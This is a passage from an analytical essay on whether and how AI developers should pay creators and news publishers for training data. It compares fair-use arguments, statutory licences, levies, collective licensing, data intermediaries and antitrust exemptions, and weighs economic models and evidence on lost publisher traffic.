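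An existing market helps the labels, but it does not fully remove the circularity. The *Amicus Curiae Brief of the Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026) points out that a developer buys a licence partly for protection from a lawsuit. The price of that protection depends on the disputed right. Licences that a developer would want even if sure of winning in court would be better evidence. The Justice Department gives the example of access to paywalled or real-time material, but a price for access does not establish a price for permission to train.

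The circularity objection does not affect the argument that AI reduces the supply of news by taking visits from publishers. A newspaper that loses 600,000 visits loses the advertising income from them, whether or not anyone is entitled to charge for training.

### Too many owners to ask

Sag's objection to licensing at internet scale begins with the amount of text. Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). Sag and the law professor Peter Yu calculated that the *New York Times* would need about 316,000 years to write that much.

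A developer therefore needs text from a huge number of people, and making an agreement with each of them costs money. Suppose the 15 trillion tokens came from 150 million people who had each written 100,000. If it cost 20 dollars to find each person, agree terms and send a payment, the developer would spend 3 billion dollars, excluding the fees themselves. Many owners would be impossible to find. EFF notes that Common Crawl, a non-profit's public archive of the web, holds more than 9.5 petabytes of data, including pages copied over a decade ago.

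Reddit is the clearest example of Sag's point that developers often pay for access. It licenses its users' posts to Google and OpenAI but does not own the copyright in them and could not sue either company for infringement. He says that OpenAI pays the news groups Axel Springer and News Corp for paywalled articles and for the right to summarise them in ChatGPT.

Most of this is compatible with Stratton's answer that developers should license professional work and leave the rest of the internet for another rule. Sag shows that a leading model could not be trained on licensed text alone, but several of the deals he lists suggest that OpenAI can license the newspapers.

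It is hard to write a legal rule that separates newspaper articles from forum posts, because copyright protects both. If a court held that training requires permission, developers would be liable to millions of people they cannot find. That problem defeats a rule that requires everyone's consent, but not one that covers only owners who come forward or one that replaces consent with a fixed payment, although collective payment schemes raise doubts of their own. The Justice Department expressly takes no position on whether licensing would be feasible.

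### American firms and foreign rivals

In March 2025 OpenAI and Google told the White House that restrictions on training could help China overtake the United States, according to Malay Mail (2025). The Justice Department similarly argued that paid licensing would put American companies at a disadvantage against rivals in countries that do not consistently respect American intellectual property. It also said that only the largest companies might be able to afford the fees, and that most of the money would go to old media companies because they have published the most.

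This concern is partly reasonable. American copyright law mainly governs copying in the United States, so a company that trained its model elsewhere might avoid the fee and still sell to American customers. Applying the fee to AI services sold in the United States, wherever they were trained, would remove that advantage in the American market, but American firms would still be at a disadvantage abroad.

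The department does not estimate what licences would cost or how much they would slow companies down. Its claims are also in tension, because if the largest companies could pay, fees would not stop the firms that lead the race with China, though they might keep smaller American competitors out. AI companies already pay for electricity, chips and engineers, and few people would argue that these should be free. Without a cost estimate, the argument supports keeping fees low or exempting small firms, but it does not show that licences should be free.

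### Remedies that opponents of licences accept

People who defend free training generally do not defend a product that gives users copies of a novel. The Justice Department says that reproducing a work in an output may not be fair use, and that courts can judge such outputs case by case. OpenAI also accepts that a claim about a particular output would need its own analysis. But the department argues that a few stray reproductions could not justify an order that stops training. Liability for copied output would do little for a newspaper whose facts the system restates in different words.

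Sag thinks it may also matter whether the developer got the work lawfully. Buying copies would not cost a developer much. At 20 dollars each, one copy of every title in the pirated Books3 collection of about 190,000 books would cost 3.8 million dollars, and each author would earn the royalty on a single sale. OpenAI nonetheless argues that its downloads from Library Genesis, a pirate library, served the same transformative purpose as the training that followed. The Authors Guild (2026) and its fellow plaintiffs have asked the judge to rule that the pirating was infringement. *The DOJ Chimes In on Fair Use and AI*, by the law firm Sterne Kessler, notes that the Justice Department does not address pirated copies.

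A duty to obtain works lawfully would be worth more to a newspaper with a paywall than to one that is free to read, because the developer would have to agree a price for access. A free newspaper can post instructions telling crawlers to stay away, but the court in the OpenAI litigation called these "merely requests" when it dismissed a claim by the publisher Ziff Davis.

Sag sees a better case for licences when a system fetches current articles to answer questions, since more of the original wording reaches the user. EFF is less willing to restrict AI summaries, partly because blind people often find them easier to use than ordinary websites.

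This side of the debate offers less to people who lose work without anyone infringing their copyright. OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit* lists partnerships with newsrooms, AI tools for journalists and ways for publishers to control its crawlers, all of them voluntary. The White House suggested in March 2026 that Congress consider systems for collective licensing, but left open when a developer would need a licence.

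Labour, competition and tax policy could help people whom copyright cannot. A union can bargain over an employer's use of AI even when the employer owns the copyright. Britain's competition regulator issued the order that lets publishers opt out of Google's AI summaries, and Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet want to use digital taxes to support reporting. EFF's brief proposes none of these measures and leaves it to Congress to decide whether generative AI needs new rules.

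## The case for payment without a right to refuse

Supporters of the third position accept that there are too many owners for developers to ask, but they think developers should still pay. The law would grant permission in place of the owners. Creators would lose the right to refuse, and in return they would get money that few of them could have negotiated alone.

### Ways to charge without asking

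Musicians have worked under an arrangement like this, called a statutory licence, for more than a century. An American band can record its own version of a song that someone else has released, without the songwriter's consent, if it pays a rate that a federal tribunal sets.

A remuneration right also lets the use go ahead, but the payment is owed to the person who made the work. Even a singer who has signed everything over to a record label keeps a claim to payment that no contract can take away. Under a levy, a company pays a share of its revenue into a fund regardless of which works it used, and the fund's rules determine who benefits.

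The law can also have licensing go through a collecting society, which licenses many people's works together. Under mandatory collective management, owners cannot license their work themselves, though the society can still turn a developer down. Under an extended collective licence, the society's deal also covers owners who never joined, unless they opt out.

| Design | Who pays, and on what base | Who sets the rate | Who gets the money | Owners outside the scheme |
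|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statutory licence | Developers, per work or on sales | A public authority or tribunal | Owners of the works, usually through a society | Cannot refuse, and must register to collect |
| Remuneration right | Developers, often on sales | Societies and developers, or a tribunal if they disagree | Creators, even after selling the copyright | Cannot refuse, and must claim through a society |
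| Levy | AI companies, on revenue | Lawmakers | A fund for creators or culture | Cannot refuse, and may get nothing |
| Mandatory collective management | Developers that take a licence | The society and the developer | Owners, through the society | Cannot act alone |
| Extended collective licence | Developers that take a licence | The society and the developer | Members, and non-members who come forward | Can opt out |

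Collecting societies already offer voluntary AI licences. The Swedish music society STIM announced one in September 2025, and others exist in the United States and Britain. Wolters Kluwer's *Collective Licensing for Gen AI Training*, a legal blog post from 2026, points out that these schemes cover only owners who have heard of them and joined, so a developer still faces lawsuits from everyone else. A voluntary scheme also cannot make developers take part. The Dutch language model GPT-NL is trained only on licensed material, under contracts that in effect create a levy, according to Wolters Kluwer's *GPT-NL respects copyright*. But the large commercial developers whose revenue would make such a scheme worth running would not join.

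Relying on private deals may also favour the biggest companies. Peukert (2025), in *Content Licensing Agreements Will Concentrate Markets Without Standardized Access*, argues that without a standard regime only the largest AI firms will be able to get the data, and that both AI and content production will then become more concentrated.

### Paying for work that does not exist yet

Christian Peukert, an economist at the University of Lausanne, made the fullest economic case for a statutory licence in *The economics of copyright and AI* (2025), a study for the European Parliament. He distinguishes existing works from new ones. Paying for a novel from 2015 cannot affect whether it was written, but the prospect of payment may lead someone to write a novel in 2028. He concludes that policy should protect the creation of new works, because AI systems lose value as their training data goes out of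 date.

Some historical evidence supports him. When Napoleon's conquests brought copyright to parts of Italy, composers there wrote more and better operas. Britain in 1814 and the United States in 1998 lengthened copyright terms, including those of existing works. Prices rose, and creators produced little or no extra work.

Old and new work are harder to separate in practice. Peukert acknowledges that income from old works may fund new ones, as it does for a novelist who lives on her earlier books while writing the next. Someone deciding whether to write in 2028 may also look at how the government treated books published in 2015. People who think developers owe money for what they have already taken are making a claim about fairness, which an argument about incentives does not address.

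### How the study ranks the options

In Peukert's model, the value of AI to its users depends on how much existing work developers may train on and on whether new work arrives fast enough to replace what goes stale. With his settings, the formula is:

value = (share of works available)^2.88 × stock of works × √(new work ÷ new work needed)

The exponent of 2.88 means that leaving out a few works does disproportionate damage, because the missing works tend to differ from the rest. AI firms pay creators a percentage of the firms' sales, and the money covers the cost of producing new work. The last term cannot exceed one, so once there is enough new work to keep the stock fresh, a higher royalty only raises prices.

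Peukert then fits the model to data. He puts AI's annual benefit to American users at about 97 billion dollars beyond what they pay, based on experiments that offered people money to give it up, and the industry's American revenue at about 2.25 billion. He assumes that creators who get nothing produce 21 per cent less, the drop in uploads on the photography site Unsplash after it released pictures for commercial AI use. He sets administrative costs at 10 per cent, the average for 19 European collecting societies.

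The statutory licence yields the largest total benefits, 98.8 billion dollars a year. Users get 96.7 billion and AI firms 2.3 billion. Creators receive about 2.2 billion but spend almost as much producing the extra work, so they gain only 3 million. A licensing market with equal bargaining power between the two sides yields 84.6 billion. A free exception, which lets anyone train on anything without paying, yields 79.8 billion, or 73.9 billion with an opt-out. The opt-out ranks last of these because it takes works away from developers and raises no money for new ones.

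Peukert says the figures illustrate how the model works and are not policy advice. That caution is warranted because some of the largest gaps rest on thin evidence. The estimated loss of about a fifth of the benefits under the free exception comes almost entirely from a fall of about a fifth in uploads to Unsplash, since his settings make total benefits shrink in the same proportion as new work. If uploads had fallen by 5 per cent, the estimated loss would have been about 5 billion dollars instead of 19 billion. There is no strong reason to think that reporters respond to AI as amateur photographers do.

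The royalty that Peukert calls modest takes about half of AI firms' sales in his model. The firms have no other costs, so their sales equal the 2.3 billion they keep plus the roughly 2.2 billion they pay to creators. By his equations, the royalty roughly doubles the price of AI but reduces use by little more than 1 per cent, because users value AI far above its price. A real company would have to pay for chips and engineers out of the other half. If sales were ten times larger, a royalty of about 5 per cent would raise the same sum.

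The figure of 2.2 billion dollars is itself shaky. Nobody has counted the works that AI depends on, so Peukert derives the stock, about 404, from his demand curve. He assumes that 1.5 per cent of it goes stale each month and that making a new work costs 1.64 dollars, an estimate he adapts from research on songs. Multiplying 404 by 1.5 per cent, by the 21 per cent shortfall and by 1.64 gives about 2.1, which the study treats as billions of dollars. The study also appears to compare the cost of one month of new work with a year of benefits. Twelve months of new work would cost more than 20 billion dollars, about as much as the new work adds, so the free exception would do roughly as well as the licence.

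The licensing market scores badly in that simulation because royalties absorb more than nine-tenths of sales. Creators clear 32.2 billion dollars and AI firms keep 1.3 billion. Few publishers would recognise this outcome. By Peukert's own account, actual deals between developers and content providers totalled at least 300 million dollars by September 2025.

Peukert tested what happens when a regulator picks the wrong rate. Setting it slightly too high does little harm, since it only makes AI somewhat more expensive. Setting it too low does more harm because it leaves new work unfunded. He therefore advises erring on the high side. The room for error narrows if a few firms dominate AI, if administration is expensive or if creative work costs a lot to produce. With high overheads or weak competition, the best royalty can fall close to zero.

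Peukert's simulation also gives the statutory licence an advantage by assuming that the authority knows the right rate and that all the money pays for new work. Real authorities have found both difficult to achieve.

### What earlier schemes did

Congress set the rate for recording someone else's song at 2 cents a copy in 1909 and did not raise it until 1978, by which time consumer prices had risen more than sixfold. Three copyright royalty judges now review American music rates every five years. This keeps rates from going unchanged for decades, but the process is slow. In 2018 the judges decided what streaming services should pay songwriters and music publishers for 2018 to 2022. The services appealed, and the final rates did not come out until 2023.

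For some rates, the judges estimate what a willing buyer would pay a willing seller, using private deals as evidence. If developers had a legal right to train on everything, there would be few such deals. Music owners already under compulsory licences complain that these keep them from getting full market value, according to PYMNTS's *EU Parliament Report Endorses Compulsory Copyright Licensing for AI Training* (2025).

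American internet radio offers a more encouraging precedent. Stations pay a statutory rate, and the law gives half of the money to the owner of the recording, 45 per cent to the featured performers and 5 per cent to session musicians and backing singers. Performers get their share directly, whatever their contract with the label says.

Levies have a different weakness, which is the choice of products to cover. West Germany began charging for recording equipment in 1965 to compensate musicians and authors for home copying, and much of Europe followed. In 1992 the United States introduced a similar charge on digital audio recorders and blank media. An appeals court held in 1999 that a portable MP3 player was not such a recorder, and ordinary computers were not covered either. Music copying moved to devices outside the law, and the charge became nearly worthless. An AI levy on chatbot subscriptions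 could fail in the same way if companies give the chatbot away and earn their money from advertising or office software.

### Two European proposals

Arthur Mensch, who runs the French AI developer Mistral, proposed a levy in *AI companies should pay a content levy in Europe*, published in the *Financial Times* in March 2026. He says the existing European rule, which lets companies train on a work unless its owner has opted out, has failed both sides because owners cannot protect works that spread uncontrolled across the web and developers do not know what they may use.

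Under his plan, every company selling AI models in Europe, wherever it is based, would pay a share of its revenue. Mistral suggested 1.0 to 1.5 per cent, according to AFP. The money would go to a central European fund that invests in new content and supports the cultural sector. In exchange, companies would be protected from lawsuits over training on material available on the web. Private deals with publishers would continue.

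Mistral stands to gain from this plan, as it would get legal protection for a small charge that its much larger American rivals would also pay. The plan does fit Peukert's argument about new work, because the fund would invest in future content. A writer whose books Mistral had already used would have no particular claim on the fund.

Open Future's *Sharing the Value of AI training* (2026) would give creators a claim to payment but end owners' right to opt out of training on openly available content. Companies would pay into a single EU fund a percentage of their EU revenue from supplying access to models trained on publicly available content, even if they trained the models elsewhere. Research and the release of open-source models would be exempt until someone supplied the model commercially. Open Future, a European think tank, consulted Mistral and the image-model developer Black Forest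 Labs but says the plan is its own.

Most of the fund would go to creators and rightsholders through collecting societies. Authors and performers would be guaranteed a share and could not sign away their right to payment. A fixed share would go to libraries, archives, museums, public broadcasters and open knowledge projects, which also supply training data. India's government has also floated a revenue-linked payment, but only registered rightsholders would receive it, according to Bot Populi's *Who Pays for the Commons*.

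Under Open Future's plan, owners could refuse only by putting their work behind a paywall and licensing it separately. This suits a newspaper that already sells subscriptions, but a free local news site would lose readers if it added a paywall. The plan does not cover retrieval, so the site could still refuse or charge when an AI system fetched its stories to answer questions. Control over retrieval may matter more to news publishers than the levy.

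Open Future says it has not yet decided where to draw the line for open models, how large each group's share should be, or how to count access to a model that a company does not sell separately. The last problem undid the American levy on recorders.

### What one per cent would pay for

Suppose AI companies earn 10 billion dollars a year in the countries that adopt a 1 per cent levy. The levy raises 100 million dollars, and administration takes 10 per cent of that. If 500,000 creators share the remaining 90 million, the average payment is 180 dollars a year.

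That amount might please someone who never expected to be paid for old blog posts, but it would not keep a reporter in journalism or replace the income of an illustrator whose clients have switched to AI images. Paying each of the 500,000 people 5,000 dollars would require a levy of nearly 28 per cent. Few creators would receive the average, since the fund could pay by use, by sales or by need.

If the fund spent the same 90 million dollars on fewer things, it could pay for 2,250 investigations like the one into nursing homes, which cost 40,000 dollars. That is an argument for Mensch's kind of fund if the aim is more reporting, but not if the aim is to pay people for the use of their work. The money would go to other people's investigations, and the 499,000 or so who get nothing will object.

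A payment linked to AI revenue could also speed up creators' loss of customers to AI. *Paying Creators for Training Data Can Increase AI Displacement* (Luo, Manzoor and colleagues, 2026) models a platform that sells two creators' work alongside an AI system trained on it, much as the picture agency Shutterstock does with its contributors' work. If the platform pays nothing for training, it has to keep the weaker creator selling, because otherwise she would leave and take her training data with her. If she gets a share of the AI revenue, she stays even when she sells nothing. The platform then raises the price of the creators' work, and her buyers turn to the AI system.

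Both creators in the model earn more with the payment, while buyers are worse off. An industry-wide levy would work somewhat differently, because AI developers do not set newspaper prices and creators could not withdraw their work. But creators can apparently gain income from AI payments while losing their audience, and a journalist may care about both.

### Doubts about whether it could work

In the scientific journal *PNAS* in 2026, Pamela Samuelson, a copyright scholar at the University of California, Berkeley, assessed collective licensing for AI training, including statutory payments and levies on commercial AI products. *At the boundary* (Ho, Nyarko and colleagues, 2026), which introduces the issue's papers on law and AI, reports that she found prohibitive transaction costs and hard economic and practical problems. Large publishers may be able to negotiate their own licences, but individual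 authors face such high costs that collective licensing is infeasible for them without some intervention.

In an earlier law review article, Samuelson objected that a licence would have to cover nearly every kind of content, and that it was unclear whether developers should pay once or each time they train. Stephens, in *Using Copyrighted Content to Train AI*, complains that she raises almost every conceivable objection. Gervais and Finlay (2026), in *Collective Management*, argue by contrast that collecting societies are uniquely equipped to help creators earn money from their rights. Their paper appeared with the Copyright Clearance Center, an American body that sells collective licences.

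A levy on revenue would avoid some of the difficulties Samuelson raises, because the collector needs the company's accounts but does not have to know which books the company used or how often. Dividing the money is harder, and the record of collecting societies is only partly reassuring. Peukert's average overhead of 10 per cent comes mostly from large music and text-copying societies in western Europe. His sample barely covers film, press publishers and visual artists, and a society that had to find every blogger would probably cost more to run. A scheme that paid for particular works would also need to check what developers had used, which is why the University of Southampton's *UoS Creative Sovereignty Policy Brief* combines a compulsory licence with disclosure of training data and audits.

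International law may be a bigger obstacle. The Berne Convention allows exceptions to copyright only in certain special cases that neither conflict with normal exploitation of the work nor unreasonably harm the owner's interests. A licence covering nearly all published work is hard to describe as a special case. According to Wolters Kluwer's blog, a licence broad enough to protect developers might fail this test, and one narrow enough to pass would cover the copying done in training but not a model's output. A developer could then still be sued if its model repeated a memorised passage.

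An extended collective licence has a better chance, since owners can leave. But the second part of Wolters Kluwer's *Collective Licensing for Gen AI Training* explains that in the EU a national version could apply only to works whose owners had already opted out of the existing training exception, and that those owners would have to opt out again to avoid the licence. Spain drafted such a scheme in November 2024 and withdrew it two months later, after authors' organisations objected.

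Some creators would reject any of these schemes at any price. Peukert argues that an owner who withdraws a work ignores the loss to everyone who uses AI, and that society is better off overall when owners have less bargaining power. This follows from his model, which counts money and the value of AI to its users, but not the distress of a novelist whose books are used to train a system she despises. Complete Music Update's *EU report says statutory licensing is the best way to balance copyright* (2025) describes the statutory licence as the approach that neither AI companies nor copyright owners want.

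### Supporting journalism outside copyright

Governments can also secure payment for reporting without deciding who owns what. Australia's bargaining code of 2021 lets the government designate a digital platform, which must then negotiate with news businesses. If they fail to agree, an arbitrator picks one side's final offer. At first, the threat of designation was enough to get Google and Meta to sign more than 30 deals, worth over 200 million Australian dollars a year according to Rod Sims, who led the competition regulator at the time. In March 2024, Meta announced that it would not renew its deals. The government responded that December with plans for a charge on large platforms, which they could reduce by paying publishers.

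Canada had a worse experience with its Online News Act of 2023. Meta responded by blocking news on Facebook and Instagram there, so publishers lost that audience and got no money from the company. Google agreed to pay 100 million Canadian dollars a year, which goes to news organisations largely according to how many journalists they employ.

A bargaining code of this kind removes the seller's weakness in negotiations but leaves the buyer free to walk away. AI developers could walk away from retrieval by no longer fetching Canadian stories, but walking away from training would be harder because their models have already learned from those stories.

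Tax credits do not depend on a platform's cooperation. Since 2023 Canada has refunded 35 per cent of a journalist's salary, up to 29,750 Canadian dollars, to qualifying news organisations. The money rises with every reporter they hire. That is the sort of incentive needed in Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet's model, and a lump sum for an archive does not provide it. The credit does nothing for freelancers, and it rewards an outlet equally for a reporter who investigates nursing homes and one who rewrites press releases.

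A public fund can choose what kind of reporting to buy. In Britain, the BBC uses licence-fee money to pay for about 165 reporters who work for local news organisations and cover councils and other public bodies. Any news outlet in the scheme can run their stories. The scheme doesn't need to prevent copying, because the reporters' wages don't depend on selling their work.

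## The case for a market run through an intermediary

Dai, Farboodi and colleagues (2026), in *Market Design for AI*, argue that creators with a legal right to refuse would still earn too little to do their best work, even if finding owners and agreeing terms cost nothing. Many supporters of licensing expect that right to secure creators a decent price. Dai and colleagues also reject free use, since creators in their model do no work if nobody pays them. They propose that one organisation, a data intermediary, bargain with the AI firm for all the creators together.

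### Why a single buyer pays too little

The model has one AI firm and a fixed group of creators. The firm first offers each creator a price per unit of effort, and each creator then decides how much effort to make. The firm buys the finished work, combines it, and earns more when its AI's answers are more accurate.

Effort reduces a creator's own errors, but not those that come from a convention or prejudice many creators share. Dai and colleagues call creators original if their work has little of this shared error.

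Suppose an original writer produces work worth $100 an hour to the AI firm. Each hour is harder to spare than the last, so the tenth hour costs the writer $10 in effort and lost time, the fiftieth $50 and the hundredth $100. A writer offered $50 an hour therefore works 50 hours. The best total would be 100 hours, because every hour before the hundredth is worth more to the firm than it costs the writer.

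The firm stops at $50. If it offered $51, it would get one more hour, worth $100, but it would pay $51 for that hour and an extra dollar for each of the first 50, or $101 more. A buyer with this much control over the price is called a monopsonist, and it profits by buying less than it should.

The example can also include two conventional writers who have the same costs as the original writer but share blind spots with each other. An hour from either is also worth $100 at first, but the value falls as the two writers' work overlaps. The best amount is 25 hours each. The firm offers each writer about $17.40 an hour and gets 17.4 hours from each, or 70 per cent of the best amount, compared with 50 per cent for the original writer.

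This difference is the "originality penalty". The firm gains less from holding down conventional writers' pay, because it would lose hours they spend reporting what everybody needs to know. With a very large number of identical conventional writers, Dai and colleagues calculate that each does about 79 per cent of the best amount of work. The pattern may not hold when someone's work is so redundant that it helps only to cancel out the common error.

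The word "penalty" could mislead, since the original writer still earns almost three times as much per hour as the others. It means that the gap between the work done and the work that would be worth doing is larger for the original writer than for the others.

An earlier draft by Farboodi, Golrezaei and Shahshahani (2026), also called *Market Design for AI*, attributed the shortfall partly to the overlap between creators' work. The July version attributes it to the firm's market power, with the overlap determining only who bears it. If market power is the cause, competition among AI firms might help creators, but probably less than competition among employers helps workers. Two AI firms can license the same article, so neither has to outbid the other unless one wants it exclusively.

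### How better AI could spoil its own data

Dai and colleagues then follow the market over time. Some creators are innovators who work independently, while others, the rank and file, use AI to help them write. As the AI improves, the rank and file rely on it more, so their work shares more of the AI's errors. The developer trains the next model on that work. Data also goes out of date, so the developer has to keep buying it.

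In this part of the model, original work does not become more expensive as it gets scarcer, because the firm is assumed to be unable to tell who is original when it buys text in bulk, so it pays everyone the same price. Suppose original work is worth $100 an hour and the firm already has so much conventional text that more is worth almost nothing. If the firm buys from four conventional writers for every original one, an average hour is worth about $20, and the firm will not pay more than that. Original writers who can earn more elsewhere leave.

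Conventional text cannot replace them, however much of it the firm buys, because the shared error never averages out. Dai and colleagues derive a ceiling on the AI's accuracy. With one simple choice of settings, the ceiling is 1 if writers take nothing from the AI, and 0.5 if each unit of accuracy adds two units to the spread of the shared error. They call this the "curse of precision". It resembles model collapse, in which a model deteriorates by training on its own output, but here the ceiling remains even though people keep supplying new work.

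The result is more a warning about buying text in bulk than a forecast. The model does not show that innovators will leave, since that depends on what else they can earn. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that innovators would stay if the firm could pay them separately, and a developer that signs a contract with one newspaper already does something similar. The firm in the model also maximizes only immediate profit. A developer planning several years ahead would have a reason to keep original writers in business, and it might improve its models in other ways, such as by training them on problems whose answers software can check.

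### What the intermediary changes

In the example with three writers, the intermediary would pay $100 an hour for original work and $25 for conventional work. The original writer would then work 100 hours and the other two 25 hours each. But the firm would pay $10,000 for the original work, which is exactly what that work is worth to it, so it would make nothing on that writer. If all the writers were original, the firm could not cover the intermediary's running costs.

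Dai and colleagues therefore add lump sums, which make the contract a two-part tariff, like a phone plan with a monthly charge and a price per call. The lump sums do not depend on hours worked, so they divide the gain without giving anyone a reason to work less. The intermediary bargains with the firm over the creators' total share, then divides it among them according to how much each person's work adds to the joint gain.

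Suppose the creators get 40 per cent of the gain and the intermediary costs nothing to run:

| | Firm buys from each writer | Firm buys through the intermediary |
|---|---|---|
| Original writer's hours | 50 | 100 |
| Original writer's pay | $2,500 | $7,000 |
| Left after the cost of the writer's time | $1,250 | $2,000 |
| Each conventional writer's hours | 17.4 | 25 |
| Each conventional writer's pay | $302 | $688 |
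| Left after the cost of the writer's time | $151 | $375 |
| AI firm's profit | $3,946 | $4,125 |

Everyone gains, because the writers do more of the work that is worth doing. The original writer earns $10,000 in hourly pay and gives back a lump sum of $3,000, while each conventional writer receives an extra lump sum of $62.50. The high hourly rate, rather than the lump sums, rewards originality. The intermediary could deduct the $3,000 from earnings, but a writer who fell ill after ten hours would have earned only $1,000 and would still owe $2,000.

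The gain is also fairly small. The intermediary adds about $1,380 to what the firm and the writers make together, so it is worth having only if it costs less than that to run. If the writers took half of the gain, the firm would make $3,438 and would rather buy from each writer separately. In this example, everyone prefers the intermediary only if the writers' share is between about 25 and 43 per cent.

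Creators could demand more if they agreed to sell only through the intermediary. They would also need the law or a paywall to enforce a refusal to sell, so the intermediary cannot replace a right to refuse.

Dai and colleagues call the scheme a benchmark rather than a finished policy, because they assume the intermediary knows how original each creator is and how much effort each makes. They suggest buyers can use stand-ins for effort, such as automatic tests of computer code, but no such test exists for an investigation into nursing homes. Once originality pays four times as much, every writer has a reason to claim it, and measuring contributions is also hard.

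The results also rest on different assumptions about what the firm knows. When it underpays original creators, it knows exactly who they are, but when it drives them out of the market, it cannot tell them apart from others. Each result may hold in some setting, but a real developer would have to be somewhere in between, where the effects could be weaker.

The model with three writers also leaves out readers. A newspaper that earns most of its money from subscribers would keep reporting even if an AI firm paid it nothing, although it might report less. The model fixes the number of creators, too, so the design has no rule for newcomers, including someone who joins with 10,000 articles that an AI wrote overnight.

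### When the company that pays also sets the price

An intermediary that also sold creators' work alongside its own AI could hurt their sales. Luo and colleagues show how this could happen on a picture platform, where a share of AI revenue keeps the weaker of two creators supplying training data after she has lost all her customers.

In their model, buyers' tastes are spread evenly along a line, with a creator at each end. A picture is worth less to a buyer the further it is from that buyer's taste, but AI trained on both creators can match any taste. The platform sets one price for the creators' pictures and another for AI pictures. With the values used in one of their charts, and prices scaled so that the weaker creator's picture is worth at most $40 and the stronger one's at most $70, the outcome for 1,000 buyers is:

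| | Before AI | AI, no payment for data | AI, payment for data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price of a creator's picture | $27.50 | $35.10 | $62.50 |
| Price of an AI picture | none sold | $55 | $55 |
| Weaker creator's sales | 125 | 49 | 0 |
| Stronger creator's sales | 425 | 349 | 75 |
| AI sales | none | 602 | 925 |
| Weaker creator's income | $1,031 | $516 | $7,631 |

Without payment, the platform's price leaves the weaker creator exactly the $516 she needs to cover her costs. With payment, the platform can charge $62.50 for pictures that are worth at most $40 to anyone who wants hers, though the AI is no better or cheaper. The platform makes about $4,000 less with payment, so in this case it would pay only if the law required it.

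Three conditions produce this result. The platform must control the price of the creators' work, its AI must match tastes well enough to replace that work, and the platform must risk losing the training data if a creator leaves. If it had bought permanent rights to her pictures, it would have less reason to protect her sales, and payment would affect those sales less.

Luo and colleagues also vary the terms of payment. In this example, sharing the AI money according to the quality of each creator's work moves about $2,080 from the weaker creator to the stronger one, but the weaker one still sells nothing. If her pictures also do little to improve the AI, her share may not cover her costs. None of the payment rules they test brings her customers back. She regains some only when AI pictures are hard enough to make, which here means that getting the right picture, worth $55, takes more than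 about $36 worth of effort.

A contract that let creators set their own prices would probably do more, though Luo and colleagues do not test one. If the AI price stayed at $55, the weaker creator would earn the most by charging about $34, and would sell to roughly 60 buyers. She would not charge less, because she would earn more from her share of an AI sale than from selling her own work at a lower price. The platform might respond by cutting the AI price.

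*Content Platform GenAI Regulation via Compensation* (Chaimanowong, 2026) finds that paying creators can increase human work. In its model, creators choose between making something themselves at a cost and having an AI make it for free. The AI produces too much of some kinds of content and too little of others, so consumers engage less and the platform earns less. If the platform shares some of its revenue with certain creators, more of the scarce kinds are made by hand and the platform's profit rises. The platform can do this without detecting which work is AI-made.

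The two models differ mainly in what the AI can do. In Luo and colleagues' model, the AI can satisfy every taste, so the platform needs creators only for their data, while in Chaimanowong's model the AI leaves gaps that people have to fill. News may be closer to the second case when only one outlet has the story, and closer to the first once the story is public. A newspaper also sets its own subscription price, so an intermediary that only licensed its articles could not price it out of the market.

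### Who would run it, and whether it would be legal

Vincent, Prewitt and Li (2025), in *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration*, suggest building intermediaries out of existing groups, such as unions, non-profits, online communities and joint ventures within journalism or science. They also mention government-supported data trusts. These bodies would negotiate payment, how AI firms may use the work, and what the firms must report. Members would also have to block unlicensed access to their work.

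Dai and colleagues assume a regulated intermediary, which lets them set aside conflicts between the organisation and its members. The January draft considered one such conflict, in which a conventional majority could vote to abolish the reward for originality. In the example with three writers, the two conventional ones could vote to split the creators' $2,750 gain equally. Each would then make $917 instead of $375, but the original writer, who could make $1,250 by selling alone, would leave. Farboodi and colleagues suggest giving more votes to members whose work is original or has long-term value. That protects the minority only if members trust whoever decides what counts as original.

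In the United States, competition law is a more immediate obstacle. It normally forbids competitors from agreeing on prices, as Public Knowledge's *Is the JCPA Coming Back?* explains, and newspapers are competitors. Dai and colleagues think an intermediary would probably need an exemption written into law.

Joint selling can be lawful without an antitrust exemption. In 1979 the Supreme Court held that the licences sold by ASCAP and its rival BMI, each covering a whole catalogue of songs at one price, were not automatically illegal, partly because songwriters could still license their songs individually. But that freedom also makes it harder for an intermediary to raise prices, because an AI firm can buy directly from rights holders instead.

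Congress has considered antitrust exemptions but has not passed one for AI licensing. The Journalism Competition and Preservation Act would let certain news organisations negotiate jointly with dominant platforms. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved a version, *To provide a temporary safe harbor for publishers of online content* (2023), but it did not become law. Representative Deborah Ross introduced two bills for independent musicians in 2026, *H.R. 8994* in May and *H.R. 9253* in June, and both went to committee. The first would let musicians negotiate jointly with AI companies as well as streaming services (Robertson, 2026, *US House bill would create antitrust safe harbor*). Tech Jack Solutions reports that a federal policy framework has also recommended immunity for competitors who pool AI licences.

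Vincent and colleagues ask the American competition agencies to issue guidance or a safe harbour, a rule defining which joint ventures are allowed. They also see a possible route through state governments, whose policies can be exempt from federal competition law. Guidance would be quicker than a new law, but a later administration could withdraw it, and it would not stop an AI company from suing.

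There are good reasons to keep any exemption narrow. Public Knowledge, an American advocacy group, opposes the journalism bill. In *Is There a Middle Ground in the Tug of War*, which describes a collective body for web publishers called Real Simple Licensing, the group also warns against letting licensing costs keep new AI firms out. Vincent and colleagues acknowledge that producers could form a harmful cartel of their own.

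The journalism and music bills apply only to bargaining with dominant platforms, where the monopsony argument is strongest. A small start-up cannot hold down the price of news, and if every publisher bargained with it through one intermediary, the publishers would have the power to set the price.

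## Do producers of information earn less and make less because of AI?

Much of the case for payment depends on how much AI harms the people who produce information. Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet model how this harm could arise, and other researchers have measured several kinds of harm with different causes. An AI answer may keep a reader from visiting a newspaper's site, an AI-written romance may take a sale from a novelist, and a photographer who learns that companies train AI on her pictures may stop sharing them. A payment that makes up for one of these harms may not address the others.

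### Clicks that Google no longer sends

The best evidence on website visits comes from Agarwal and Sen's *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic* (2026), which reports an experiment with 1,065 Americans who used Google in Chrome on a desktop computer. Each participant installed an extension that recorded their searches for two weeks in early 2026. For 374 of them, chosen at random, the extension also removed Google's AI Overviews and moved the other results up to fill the space. Another 396 saw Google as usual. Few participants noticed a change.

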